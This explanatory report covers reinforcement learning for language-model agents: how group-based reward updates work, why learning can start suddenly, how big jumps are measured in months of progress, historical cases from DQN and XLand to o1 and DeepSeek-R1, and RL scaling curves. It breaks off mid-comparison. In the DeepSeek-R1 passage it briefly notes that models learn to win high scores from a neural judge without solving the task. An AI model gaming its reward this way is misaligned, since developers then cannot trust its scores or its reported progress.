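# Signs and timing of a breakthrough in reinforcement learning for agents

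## What would count as a breakthrough in reinforcement learning for agents

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training an AI system by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. An agent is an AI system that completes a task by taking many actions in sequence, such as running code, reading the error message, editing a file or opening a website. Most present agents are language models, and since 2024 RL has driven much of their progress. Researchers disagree about whether RL is close to producing a much larger jump than any so far. They disagree partly because they use "breakthrough" for quite different events, and partly because RL training can show no progress for a long time and then progress very quickly.

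### How an agent learns from reward

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The resulting base model can imitate most kinds of text, but pre-training does not reward it for completing tasks. To provide that reward, the developer assembles environments, each consisting of a task, a setting in which the agent can act, and a check that scores the outcome. The check may be a set of unit tests in programming or a comparison with the known answer in mathematics. Researchers call a score from such a check a verifiable reward because a program can compute it without a human judge.

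The model then makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same task. The check scores each one, and an update shifts the model's parameters slightly to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely. The updated model attempts the next batch of tasks, and the loop repeats thousands of times.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for the update. It values each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Suppose the model attempts a task 16 times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 4 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25. Subtracting it from each reward gives an advantage of +0.75 for every success and -0.25 for every failure. An attempt's advantage determines whether the update makes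 it more or less likely, and how strongly. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.43, which gives +1.73 and -0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its normalised advantage would have been +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. The division seems to matter little, since *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar performance for models trained with and without it.

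The Chinese company DeepSeek published the settings of one well-known RL run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Fixed rules set the reward based on whether the answer was right and whether the output kept to the required format. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as the judge for these tasks because models in large RL runs tend to learn to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

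That run trained a model to reason about questions with short answers. Agents are trained with the same loop, but their rollouts are longer. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) applies the same group formula to models that call external tools. Longer rollouts are harder to learn from because, in the simplest version, one score covers the whole attempt. If an agent takes 100 sensible actions and makes one fatal mistake, the update discourages all 101 actions.

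### Why learning can start suddenly

When all 16 attempts fail, the mean reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update. The group also contributes nothing when all 16 succeed, though by then the model has little left to learn from the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that, with pass/fail rewards, only a group with both successes and failures provides a learning signal.

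If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all 16 attempts in a group fail is (1 - p)^16, so the chance of at least one success is 1 - (1 - p)^16. That chance is about 1.6% for a base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 15% at one in 100, and 81% at one in 10.

In a batch of DeepSeek's size, assuming for simplicity that all 32 questions are equally hard, a success rate of one in 1,000 gives an average of half a usable group per update, and about 60% of updates contain no successes. At one in 10, about 26 of the 32 groups are usable. A model that improves from the lower rate to the higher one therefore gets about fifty times as much usable feedback per update, and each improvement along the way increases the amount. As a result, the run's reward stays near its minimum at first and then climbs steeply.

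Empty groups are common in practice, at least with small models. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 74% of groups produced no learning signal in an experiment with a one-billion-parameter model on elementary Python problems. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on 64,000 prompts with 8 attempts at each. Many of the hard prompts went for long stretches without a correct attempt, and the waste was greater for the weaker model.

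More sophisticated algorithms do not easily solve this problem. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model a path-finding puzzle that it never solved at the start, on a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. They tried plain RL and three methods meant to help when reward is scarce, by crediting individual steps or encouraging varied answers. All four stayed at zero. On a three-branch version, where the model began with about 20% success, all four worked. Plain RL learned to solve the ten-branch puzzles once half the training set was replaced with five-branch puzzles with paths of five nodes. The choice of easier puzzle was critical. With two-branch puzzles in the mix, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering, which is not enough when there are ten.

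*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) documents a case in which learning took off suddenly. The tasks came from an old puzzle game, rewritten in a programming notation that could not have appeared in pre-training. On one family of puzzles, the base model failed all 128 attempts, and RL with a plain pass/fail reward made no progress. The researchers first gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 updates, with fully correct programs still below 0.01%. Using that phase as a warm-up, they then switched to a pass/fail reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed under 1% for roughly 450 more updates, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

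Not every run looks like this, and *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that gives a plausible reason. The paper analyses a very simple transformer (the network design behind most language models) that already performs single steps correctly and must learn to chain them. When the training problems cover an even range of lengths, each length becomes learnable while slightly shorter problems still provide a training signal, so progress is steady. When the range has large gaps, the model finishes learning from one length long before it can start learning from the next, so progress alternates between plateaus and abrupt jumps. Experiments on multiplying long numbers followed the same pattern, except that some runs with widely spaced digit lengths never left the plateau.

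A company trains on many tasks of mixed difficulty, so thousands of small jumps at different times can average out to what looks like smooth progress from outside. Sun and colleagues note that averages over mixed problem sets also hide what happens on the few very hard problems. Sudden gains on one kind of task are therefore ordinary in RL, and a change has to be bigger than that to count as a breakthrough.

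### Three developments that go by one name

Some people use "breakthrough" to mean a scale-up of existing methods that yields broad transfer. Companies keep the same training loop but use far more computation and far more environments, and at some point agents improve markedly on kinds of task that nobody trained them on. Without this transfer, each new skill needs its own environments and rollouts, and further scaling only adds to the list of skills. In 2025 a common argument for expecting such a jump was that earlier scale-ups had used poor environments and that good ones would soon arrive. Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, arguing that the existing trend already included steady improvement in environments.

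Others mean a new method that learns from far less experience, or one that keeps learning after deployment. Current methods need a lot of experience. At the default settings of Sun and colleagues, the 450 updates before the jump take about 346,000 rollouts, for a puzzle family with 742 training problems. A method that needed only a few dozen attempts would make it practical to train agents on work where attempts are slow or expensive, such as running a laboratory experiment or managing a project for a month. With continual learning, an agent would make lasting improvements from experience on the job without losing earlier skills, so developers would not need to foresee every task before release. Spending more on the current training loop would not obviously produce either kind of method.

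The most consequential breakthrough would be AI systems that produce their own training tasks and so speed up their own improvement. Better agents would build better environments, which would train better agents. According to Redwood Research's essay, this loop could accelerate progress, but there is no reason to expect a sharp threshold. The effect should grow gradually, in the essay's account, because AI systems will help people build mediocre environments long before they can build good ones alone. That is a sensible default, though it rests on a judgement about how the process would unfold and little direct measurement. The essay also notes that the effect would be hard to see in the data.

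The three would also look different on a chart. A successful scale-up or a one-time gain in learning efficiency raises performance, after which progress may return to its old rate. Self-generated training changes the rate itself, so it could easily be the least visible of the three at first, even if it eventually has the largest effect. If progress ran at one and a half times its usual speed, the field would be only three months ahead of schedule after half a year, and twelve months ahead after two years.

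### Measuring a jump in months

Talk of schedules suggests a unit. The size of a jump is the number of months of ordinary progress that it is worth.

One way to measure a breakthrough is by effective compute, which counts a better method as though it were extra hardware. If a new technique matches the old performance with a quarter of the computation, it is a 4x gain. In September 2025, Greenblatt estimated in a Redwood Research essay that even a 4x gain amounts to only about half a year of progress. This fits his estimate in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that a year of overall AI progress is equivalent to about a 15x gain in effective compute. Gains multiply, so the conversion uses logarithms: 12 × log 4 / log 15 = 6.1 months.

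*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on the usual size of such improvements. He says every leading company regularly finds them, often of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. The table converts these sizes, and Greenblatt's 4x, into months.

| Gain in effective compute | Months of overall progress, at 15x a year | Months of software progress, at 3x a year | Months of software progress, at 10x a year |
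|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2x | 3.1 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| 4x | 6.1 | 15.1 | 7.2 |
| 10x | 10.2 | 25.2 | 12.0 |

The last two columns compare a gain with progress in algorithms and data alone, leaving out growth in hardware. These numbers are very uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. If "several-fold" means threefold, a 4x gain equals about fifteen months of software progress, but at tenfold it equals about seven.

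Measuring progress by the gain in effective compute has a further problem that is particular to RL. Khatri and colleagues found that performance levels off as RL compute grows, and that different recipes level off at different heights. If a new recipe passes the old one's ceiling, no amount of extra compute would let the old recipe match it, so the gain in effective compute has no finite value. The gain can still be measured in time, by extending the earlier trend and estimating when it would have reached the new result.

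*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, applies this method to the history of technology. In its worked example, a measure that has been growing by two units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the result came 95 years early. Many AI measures grow by doubling, so their progress is counted in doublings instead of units. If a score that has doubled every six months rises eightfold in six months, it has doubled three times. That is 18 months of progress in six, so the result is a year early.

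AI Impacts recorded only jumps equal to more than ten years of progress. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a ten-year jump would multiply it by over 500 billion. That threshold is far too high for present-day AI, so it is better to measure jumps in months. Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the measure. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was not a ten-year jump in error rate, yet in its essay Redwood Research treats the large-scale deep learning that began with AlexNet as a massive break in the trend of AI as a whole.

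A large advance can leave progress on trend. Growth of 15x in a year is close to four doublings, some from more hardware and some from better methods, and companies must find gains on that scale every year to stay on trend. Greenblatt's main argument is that the trend already consists of advances that felt enormous to the people who made them. An advance worth six months of progress sustains the trend if it replaces other advances the year would have brought, but breaks it if it adds to them, so that eighteen months of progress arrive in twelve. By this standard, he judged that RL and reasoning models had probably pushed 2025 somewhat above trend, without a massive break.

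### What makes a sign useful

A sign of a coming breakthrough is worth watching if it appears early, can be observed by people outside the companies, and rarely gives false alarms. Few signs do well on all three.

Trend breaks are rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate can make most of a sign's appearances false. Suppose, for illustration, that one year in ten brings a trend break, and that a sign appears in 80% of those years but also in 20% of ordinary ones. Over a century it would appear 26 times, and 18 of those would be false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, roughly four in five appearances would be genuine.

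Excitement inside companies is an early sign of a breakthrough, and some of it leaks, but it produces many false alarms. According to Redwood Research's essay, a quarter of a year's progress feels huge from the inside, and companies have reasons to talk up their results. The essay's example is the rumour that OpenAI had made a major advance in checking answers, which spread after one of its models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind did about as well at the same contest, probably without that advance.

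Anyone can see the scores of released systems, and a jump across many unrelated tests is hard to fake, but these scores come only after training is over. Training curves are available much earlier, and Khatri and colleagues used the first half or less of long runs to predict their later course. However, normally only a company's staff can see its curves.

Even a full view of the curves would leave some doubt. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the early sign was a rise in partial credit while the model still wrote almost no fully correct programs. On one puzzle family, the model became nearly perfect once the reward switched to pass/fail. On a harder family, partial credit also rose for a while but then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

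## The historical record: earlier jumps and how often they come

Before researchers applied RL to language models, its best-known results were in games, and most came from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Several looked like breakthroughs at the time. Their later history gives some idea of which kinds of result spread to other tasks and how much warning outsiders had.

### Game-playing agents from DQN to MuZero

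DQN, which DeepMind first described in December 2013, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with the game's points as its reward. Earlier programs mostly relied on features that engineers had picked by hand. By 2015 DeepMind had run one network design with one set of settings on 49 games, and it performed more than 75% as well as a professional human tester on 29 of them. The ingredients were already public, since AlexNet had shown in 2012 that deep networks could learn from images, and other researchers had released the Atari games as a standard test. Google announced its purchase of DeepMind about five weeks after the first DQN paper.

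DQN also had trouble with missing feedback. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

Even non-experts could recognise AlphaGo as a breakthrough. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one, when many specialists thought such a win was about a decade away. People who followed the research had some warning, because in late 2014 two groups had published networks that imitated expert moves well enough to beat an established Go program without looking ahead. AlphaGo combined networks of this kind with search and with RL on games against itself.

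Its successors needed less and less human help. AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules and beat world-champion programs in chess, shogi and Go, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). MuZero (2019) was not given even the rules, and learned its own model of how each game responds to a move. But DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately on each game, so the agent that mastered chess could not play Go. DeepMind says the best agents for Atari, StarCraft II and Dota 2 had the same limit.

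The same training method worked for many tasks, but each agent was limited to the tasks it had been trained on. Learning a new task meant training again, which was possible only if the task had a fast simulator and a clear score. Most paid work has neither, which is a large part of why such impressive results changed so little outside games.

### XLand and the comparison with GPT

In July 2021 DeepMind reported agents that could play games they had never trained on. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates the terrain, objects and goals. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. An episode lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns a point for each step in which its goal is met. The agents trained on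 about 700,000 different games.

DeepMind ran each candidate task ten times and kept it only if the agent had not yet mastered it but reliably did better than random moves. This screened out tasks that were too easy or too hard to learn from. In one comparison, performance fell by about 65% without this filter.

The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve. This is a low standard, since one point out of 900 meets it. The agent's median score was 112%, where 100% meant matching the best combination of previously trained agents, which could be far from perfect play. It also played hide and seek and capture the flag well, though neither game was in its training.

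The agents failed on tasks that differed from the training worlds in some basic way. When an object was across a chasm, they fell in and stayed there. No training world had contained a pit without a way out. They could sometimes improvise a ramp to a higher floor, but failed when a task required several ramps.

The best evidence of useful transfer came from a short period of extra training. On a selection of hand-made tasks, the agents averaged 39% of the maximum conceivable score at first and 77% after 30 minutes of practice. Agents trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes reached 9% and earned no reward on most of the tasks.

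Some readers thought this was the start of something much larger. In *Did DeepMind just make a big step toward more human-like A.I.?*, a *Fortune* article, Kahn (2021) considered the work underrated. Chris Nicholson, who ran a company that trained industrial software with RL, told him, "This is the G in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Daniel Kokotajlo made a more testable claim in *DeepMind*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He compared the XLand agents to GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018, and expected that two more papers and a few more tenfold increases in computation would produce the GPT-3 of goal-directed agents. GPT-3 came two years after GPT-1, so a similar schedule would have put the jump around the middle of 2023.

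Others doubted the comparison from the start. One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that the physics never changed, that the goals used only the simplest kind of logic, and that the agents often seemed to move objects around until something worked. Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner, in *Proposal*, accepted XLand as a proof of concept but noted that GPT trained on the same language its users would later write in, whereas XLand was far from any real working environment. Researchers also had no scaling laws for how much computation an agent needs as its tasks become more complex. Meulemans and colleagues asked how confidently anyone could extrapolate to ordinary language from a GPT-3 trained and tested only on basic English.

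DeepMind followed up in January 2023 with Adaptive Agent (AdA), which *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe* describes in detail. AdA played in a richer version of XLand with hidden rules, for example that yellow and black spheres destroy each other on contact, and it had several trials to discover them. On 1,000 unseen tasks, it reached at least 80% of the possible score on 40% of them in the first trial and on 72% after thirteen trials. It learned new tasks about as fast as people did, with a few exceptions.

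The largest AdA had 533 million parameters, about 150 times as many as readers had estimated for the 2021 agents. Increasing model size had rarely helped RL agents before, and had sometimes hurt them. It helped AdA, but only under certain conditions. Among agents trained in a flat, simple world, larger ones did worse, and a large model that trained without first imitating a smaller agent learned essentially nothing. The GPT comparison had been exciting because language models were much easier to scale.

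AdA was real progress within XLand, but it did not lead to the wider jump. By the middle of 2023, no agent trained purely in simulated worlds was doing general office or programming work, and the agents that later did such work were developed from language models. The comparison with GPT was therefore wrong as a forecast of both the timing and the source of a jump. The approach might still have worked at a larger scale, since DeepMind may never have scaled it up by the extra factors of ten that Kokotajlo had in mind.

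The unseen test games made the agents look more general than they were, because they had the same physics, objects and goal language as the training games. Success on them was good evidence that the agents could play other XLand games, but weak evidence that they could use software or do laboratory work. The same doubt applies today when a company reports that an agent does well on "held-out" tasks from the same generator as its training tasks.

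### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The next jump was rumoured ten months before its release. In November 2023, the week OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that some staff had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Reuters, which had not seen the letter, linked it to a project named Q* that could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. In July 2024 it reported that the project was now called Strawberry and was aimed at reasoning. OpenAI released a preview of o1 that September.

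In hindsight the rumours pointed to the right company and roughly the right skill, but they were hard to use at the time. The best public models could already answer most school-level problems, so the one concrete claim was unimpressive, and outsiders could not tell a major advance from a minor one. The same leak could easily have come from a project that failed.

OpenAI used RL to train o1, a language model, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The launch post also included a chart showing accuracy rising with training compute, so researchers could see both the gain and a way to extend it on the first day.

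Epoch AI estimated the size of the step by asking how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier GPT models. It then found the compute at which the curve reached the score of o1-high, the version of o1 that reasons longest, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, the result was about 9x. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

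If overall progress is 15x a year, a 9x gain equals just under ten months of it. But the estimate includes the effects of both training and the far greater inference compute o1 uses on each question. Epoch AI could roughly separate the two for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which runs with or without extended thinking, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the same split held for o1, each would account for a factor of three, and the training alone would equal about five months of progress.

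There are other reasons to treat 9x as only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The curve is based on only a few models, some of which may have been trained on test questions. It ignores ordinary improvements in pre-training methods between models, which could make the estimate too low. The pairing of models is also partly guesswork, because OpenAI has not said exactly what o1 was built on. For the Claude models, the equivalent estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, centred near 10x.

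The gain was broad by the standards of earlier RL. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on all the benchmarks for which it had both, and only about 10% showed essentially no improvement. Scores on most benchmarks rose by more than five percentage points. They rose a great deal in mathematics but barely changed in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to use questions with short, checkable answers, which this kind of training rewards, so the share of real work that improved was probably smaller.

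DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, about four months after o1, and provided public evidence of how such a jump could be made. OpenAI had kept its method secret, so outsiders could suspect that o1 depended on a hidden ingredient or expensive human data. DeepSeek published a method that used fixed rules to reward correct answers, and its AIME accuracy rose by about as much as the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Other laboratories could then copy the method.

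DeepSeek's release also shows that the size of the public reaction is a poor guide to when an advance happened. A week after the release, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost almost 600 billion dollars of market value in a day, largely because investors had read that DeepSeek's training was cheap. By then, specialists had been able to test the new kind of model since September, and some OpenAI employees had reportedly been alarmed fourteen months earlier.

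### How often AI breaks its trend

If large jumps are rare, only a strong sign should change expectations much. In his Redwood Research essay on RL scale-ups, Greenblatt counts perhaps two massive trend breaks in AI over the past twenty years or so. One is deep learning at scale, beginning with AlexNet in 2012. The other is generative pre-training, beginning with GPT-1 in 2018, though he is less sure about this one. He does not count RL or reasoning models. This gives a rate of one per decade, but he says he is also sympathetic to one every twenty years or one every seven.

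The simplest way to turn such a rate into a probability is to assume that breaks arrive at random, with every year equally likely to have one. If the average gap is T years, the chance of at least one break within t years is then 1 - e^(-t/T).

| Average gap between breaks | Chance within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 13% | 35% |
| 10 years | 10% | 26% |
| 20 years | 5% | 14% |

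These are the chances of a massive break from any source, and RL for agents is only one possibility. If half of all such breaks came from RL, the chances in the ten-year row would fall to about 5% and 14%.

Two breaks in twenty years are too few to pin down a rate. If breaks arrive at random, that count is compatible (at the usual 95% level) with anything from about one per 80 years to one per three years, or a one-year chance between about 1% and 30%. The table gives a range of reasonable guesses, and the uncertainty is far greater than its three rows suggest.

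The number of past breaks is open to dispute. Someone who counts AlexNet but sees GPT-1 as part of the same long advance gets one break in twenty years. Someone who counts both separately and adds RL reasoning models gets three, or one every seven years. Greenblatt's alternative rates match these two counts, so counting o1 raises the three-year chance by about nine percentage points. Lowering the bar for a break would raise it much more. If a jump worth ten months were enough, o1 would qualify on Epoch AI's estimate, and so might several other advances that Greenblatt regards as part of the normal trend.

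The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because AI research now involves far more people and computers than it did in 2005. Suppose that research effort grew by 20% a year from 2005 to 2025 and that the rate of breaks is proportional to effort. The same two cases would then imply a current rate of more than one break every three years, and about a one in three chance of a break in the coming year.

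However, the dates of the breaks don't fit this version well. Under the same assumption, the field had spent only about a quarter of its twenty-year effort by the time of GPT-1, and there is only about a 7% chance that both breaks would fall within that quarter. A constant rate of one per decade fits better, since it gives even odds of a seven-year gap like the one from 2018 to 2025. New ideas may also become harder to find as a field grows. And if much of the extra effort only keeps AI on its existing trend, as Redwood Research argues, that effort is not also a reason to expect more breaks. Some upward adjustment for effort seems fair, but not enough to bring the estimate close to one in three.

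### Jumps in other technologies

A much larger sample exists outside AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results from the AI Impacts study after it had expanded to 38 trends. The group classed a jump as large if it brought at least 100 years of progress at once, and as robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events met both conditions. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and the SS *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it.

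The average trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, or 0.1% per year. Over three years that is a 0.3% chance, far below any figure in the table for AI. The two are not directly comparable, because a hundred-year jump is a very demanding standard and some of the trends, such as the height of the tallest building, include millennia in which almost nothing happened. For a field that moves as fast as AI, the share of progress that came in jumps is a better guide than the number of years between them. On average, large, robust jumps made up about 14% of a trend's total progress.

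Even that figure is probably too high for a typical technology, because AI Impacts mostly studied trends that someone already suspected had jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looks at a separate list of 50 technologies and finds a big jump in 12 of them. By the paper's guess, about a third of those 12 would hold up under closer study, or 8% of the list.

An advance's fame was a poor guide to whether it was a jump from the earlier trend. Penicillin produced no visible jump in the trend for syphilis deaths, partly because the previous treatment already worked. Neither of the AI trends in the study had a substantial jump, and chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 result four years ahead of trend stands out on the chart. AlphaGo's match and the enthusiasm for XLand are therefore weak evidence of a jump until somebody compares the results with an earlier trend.

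The number of jumps also depends on what a trend measures. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps of all sizes in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in the other trends. A developer can push one feature a long way by sacrificing others. The *Great Eastern*, for example, set its record but ran at a loss for years. A single benchmark is closer to a feature than to overall usefulness, so a leap on one test is weaker evidence than a smaller gain across many.

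Some of the jumps were also predictable. Aeroplanes became faster year by year after 1903, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one flew the whole distance at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, and Grace argues that a person watching the trend in rocket speed could have forecast it. In RL, tasks like the puzzles of Sun and colleagues have a similar threshold, and partial credit is the trend to watch.

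Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the growth rate. Growth changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that still needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a confirmed jump would be a reason to expect progress in the following years to be faster than the old rate.

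## Training experiments: how performance grows with RL compute

A jump would be easier to see coming if performance grew predictably with RL compute, because developers could then notice when a run departed from the expected curve. Researchers have had such curves, called scaling laws, for pre-training since about 2020. RL on language models had nothing comparable until October 2025, when Khatri and colleagues published experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). A typical run used 80 chips, which take a little over eight days to complete 16,000 GPU-hours.

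### A curve with a ceiling

Most of these experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training. After every 100 updates the model attempted each of them 16 times, and its score was the share of correct attempts. They then fitted the following curve to the scores:

R(C) = R0 + (A - R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

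R(C) is the score after C GPU-hours of RL, and R0 is the score at the start. A is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never reaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain from R0 to A. B controls how steeply the score rises. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1 and 9 times as much if B is 2. Most of the longest runs had a B between 1.6 and 2.5. The curve is S-shaped on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, so researchers call it a sigmoid or log-sigmoid law.

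Pre-training studies normally use a power law instead of a sigmoid, and Khatri and colleagues tried that too. When they fitted it to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours, it gave 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the real scores levelled off near 0.65.

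That run was also the main test of the method. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000, and the later scores fell close to the extrapolated curve. They repeated the test with Scout, a much larger model, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 hours and training to 45,000.

These predictions were easier than they sound. According to the fitted values, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. If it started with a score between 0.2 and 0.4, the second half of the run was expected to add only one or two percentage points. The ceilings of three identical smaller runs differed by up to about that much, and the researchers adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. Scout had made about 90% of its gain when its extrapolation began. The experiments therefore show that a developer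 can recognise when a run is levelling off and predict where it will end, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone can forecast the climb from its first few per cent.

### Which changes raised the ceiling

The clearest single improvement came from higher numerical precision. In a large RL system, some chips generate the rollouts and others compute the updates. The two groups run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same word, and the update formula is sensitive to the difference. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers on both groups of chips reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the update formula of DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling substantially.

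Other choices mainly changed how fast performance improved. One was to send new parameters to the rollout chips as soon as the parameters were ready, without waiting for a whole batch to finish. This reduced idle time, so training reached a similar ceiling with less compute.

The choices that raise the ceiling can't be cleanly separated from those that speed up training. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version ended within about 0.02 of the same ceiling, including the one without the precision fix and the one with the old DAPO formula. The precision fix helped again on Scout, however. The plain recipe had become unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its low ceiling was partly a guess about training it could not have completed. Much of the precision fix's gain, from 0.52 to 0.61,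 seems to have come from repairing a fault that other parts of ScaleRL apparently also repaired in part.

A new method that beats a weak recipe's ceiling may only have removed a bug that better laboratories removed long ago, so a possible breakthrough has to be compared with the best existing recipe. Comparing ceilings across papers is also risky, because not all runs follow a sigmoid curve. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses sigmoid fits for most of its runs, but for unstable ones it takes the highest observed score as the ceiling.

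### Why the better method can look worse at first

An invented example shows how ceilings and speed interact. Suppose a baseline recipe has R0 = 0.20, a ceiling of A = 0.60, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours. Method X raises A to 0.70 and changes nothing else. Method Y keeps A at 0.60 but halves Cmid to 5,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Baseline | Method X (higher ceiling) | Method Y (faster) |
|---|---|---|---|
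| 1,000 | 0.236 | 0.245 | 0.267 |
| 15,000 | 0.440 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100,000 | 0.564 | 0.655 | 0.581 |
| No limit | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.600 |

At 1,000 hours, Y is clearly ahead, and X beats the baseline by less than one percentage point, a gain that ordinary noise could hide. The curves for X and Y cross at 15,000 hours, and by 100,000 hours X leads by more than seven points. Y only has the effect of doubling the baseline's compute, while X exceeds the highest performance the baseline can reach.

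A laboratory that tests ideas in short runs would choose Y and might discard X. Real runs have shown the same pattern. Khatri and colleagues fitted the values in the first three columns of numbers in the table below, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Cmid, GPU-hours | B | Share of total gain made by 5,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 79% |
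| Longer answers allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 18% |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 21% |
| Larger model (Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 57% |

The standard run allowed about 14,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and a second run allowed longer answers of up to about 32,000. After 5,000 hours, the second run had made less than a fifth of its total gain and was well behind, but it eventually overtook the standard run. Longer answers and larger batches each raised the performance ceiling by 0.035, which is modest but exceeds the margin of error. Using a bigger model helped more than either.

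### The straight-line alternative

Many runs stop long before they level off, and then the data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, therefore used a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = Rref + b × log10(C/Cref)

Rref is the score at some reference amount of compute, Cref, and b is the gain per tenfold increase in compute. This law must fail eventually because it has no ceiling and no score can exceed 100%. It works for a while because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight.

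The invented baseline shows how hard the two laws are to tell apart. A straight line through its scores at 3,000 and 30,000 GPU-hours stays within about half a percentage point of the S-curve between those points. Doubling the compute to 60,000 hours gives 0.563 on the line and 0.543 on the curve. That gap is about as large as the margin of error in the real experiments, so a test at that scale can barely separate the two laws. At 300,000 hours they differ much more, with the line at 0.708 and the curve at 0.587.

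In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws directly in a test of about this size. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B-Base once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. They fitted both laws to the first 200 updates and continued training to update 350, which took nearly twice the compute.

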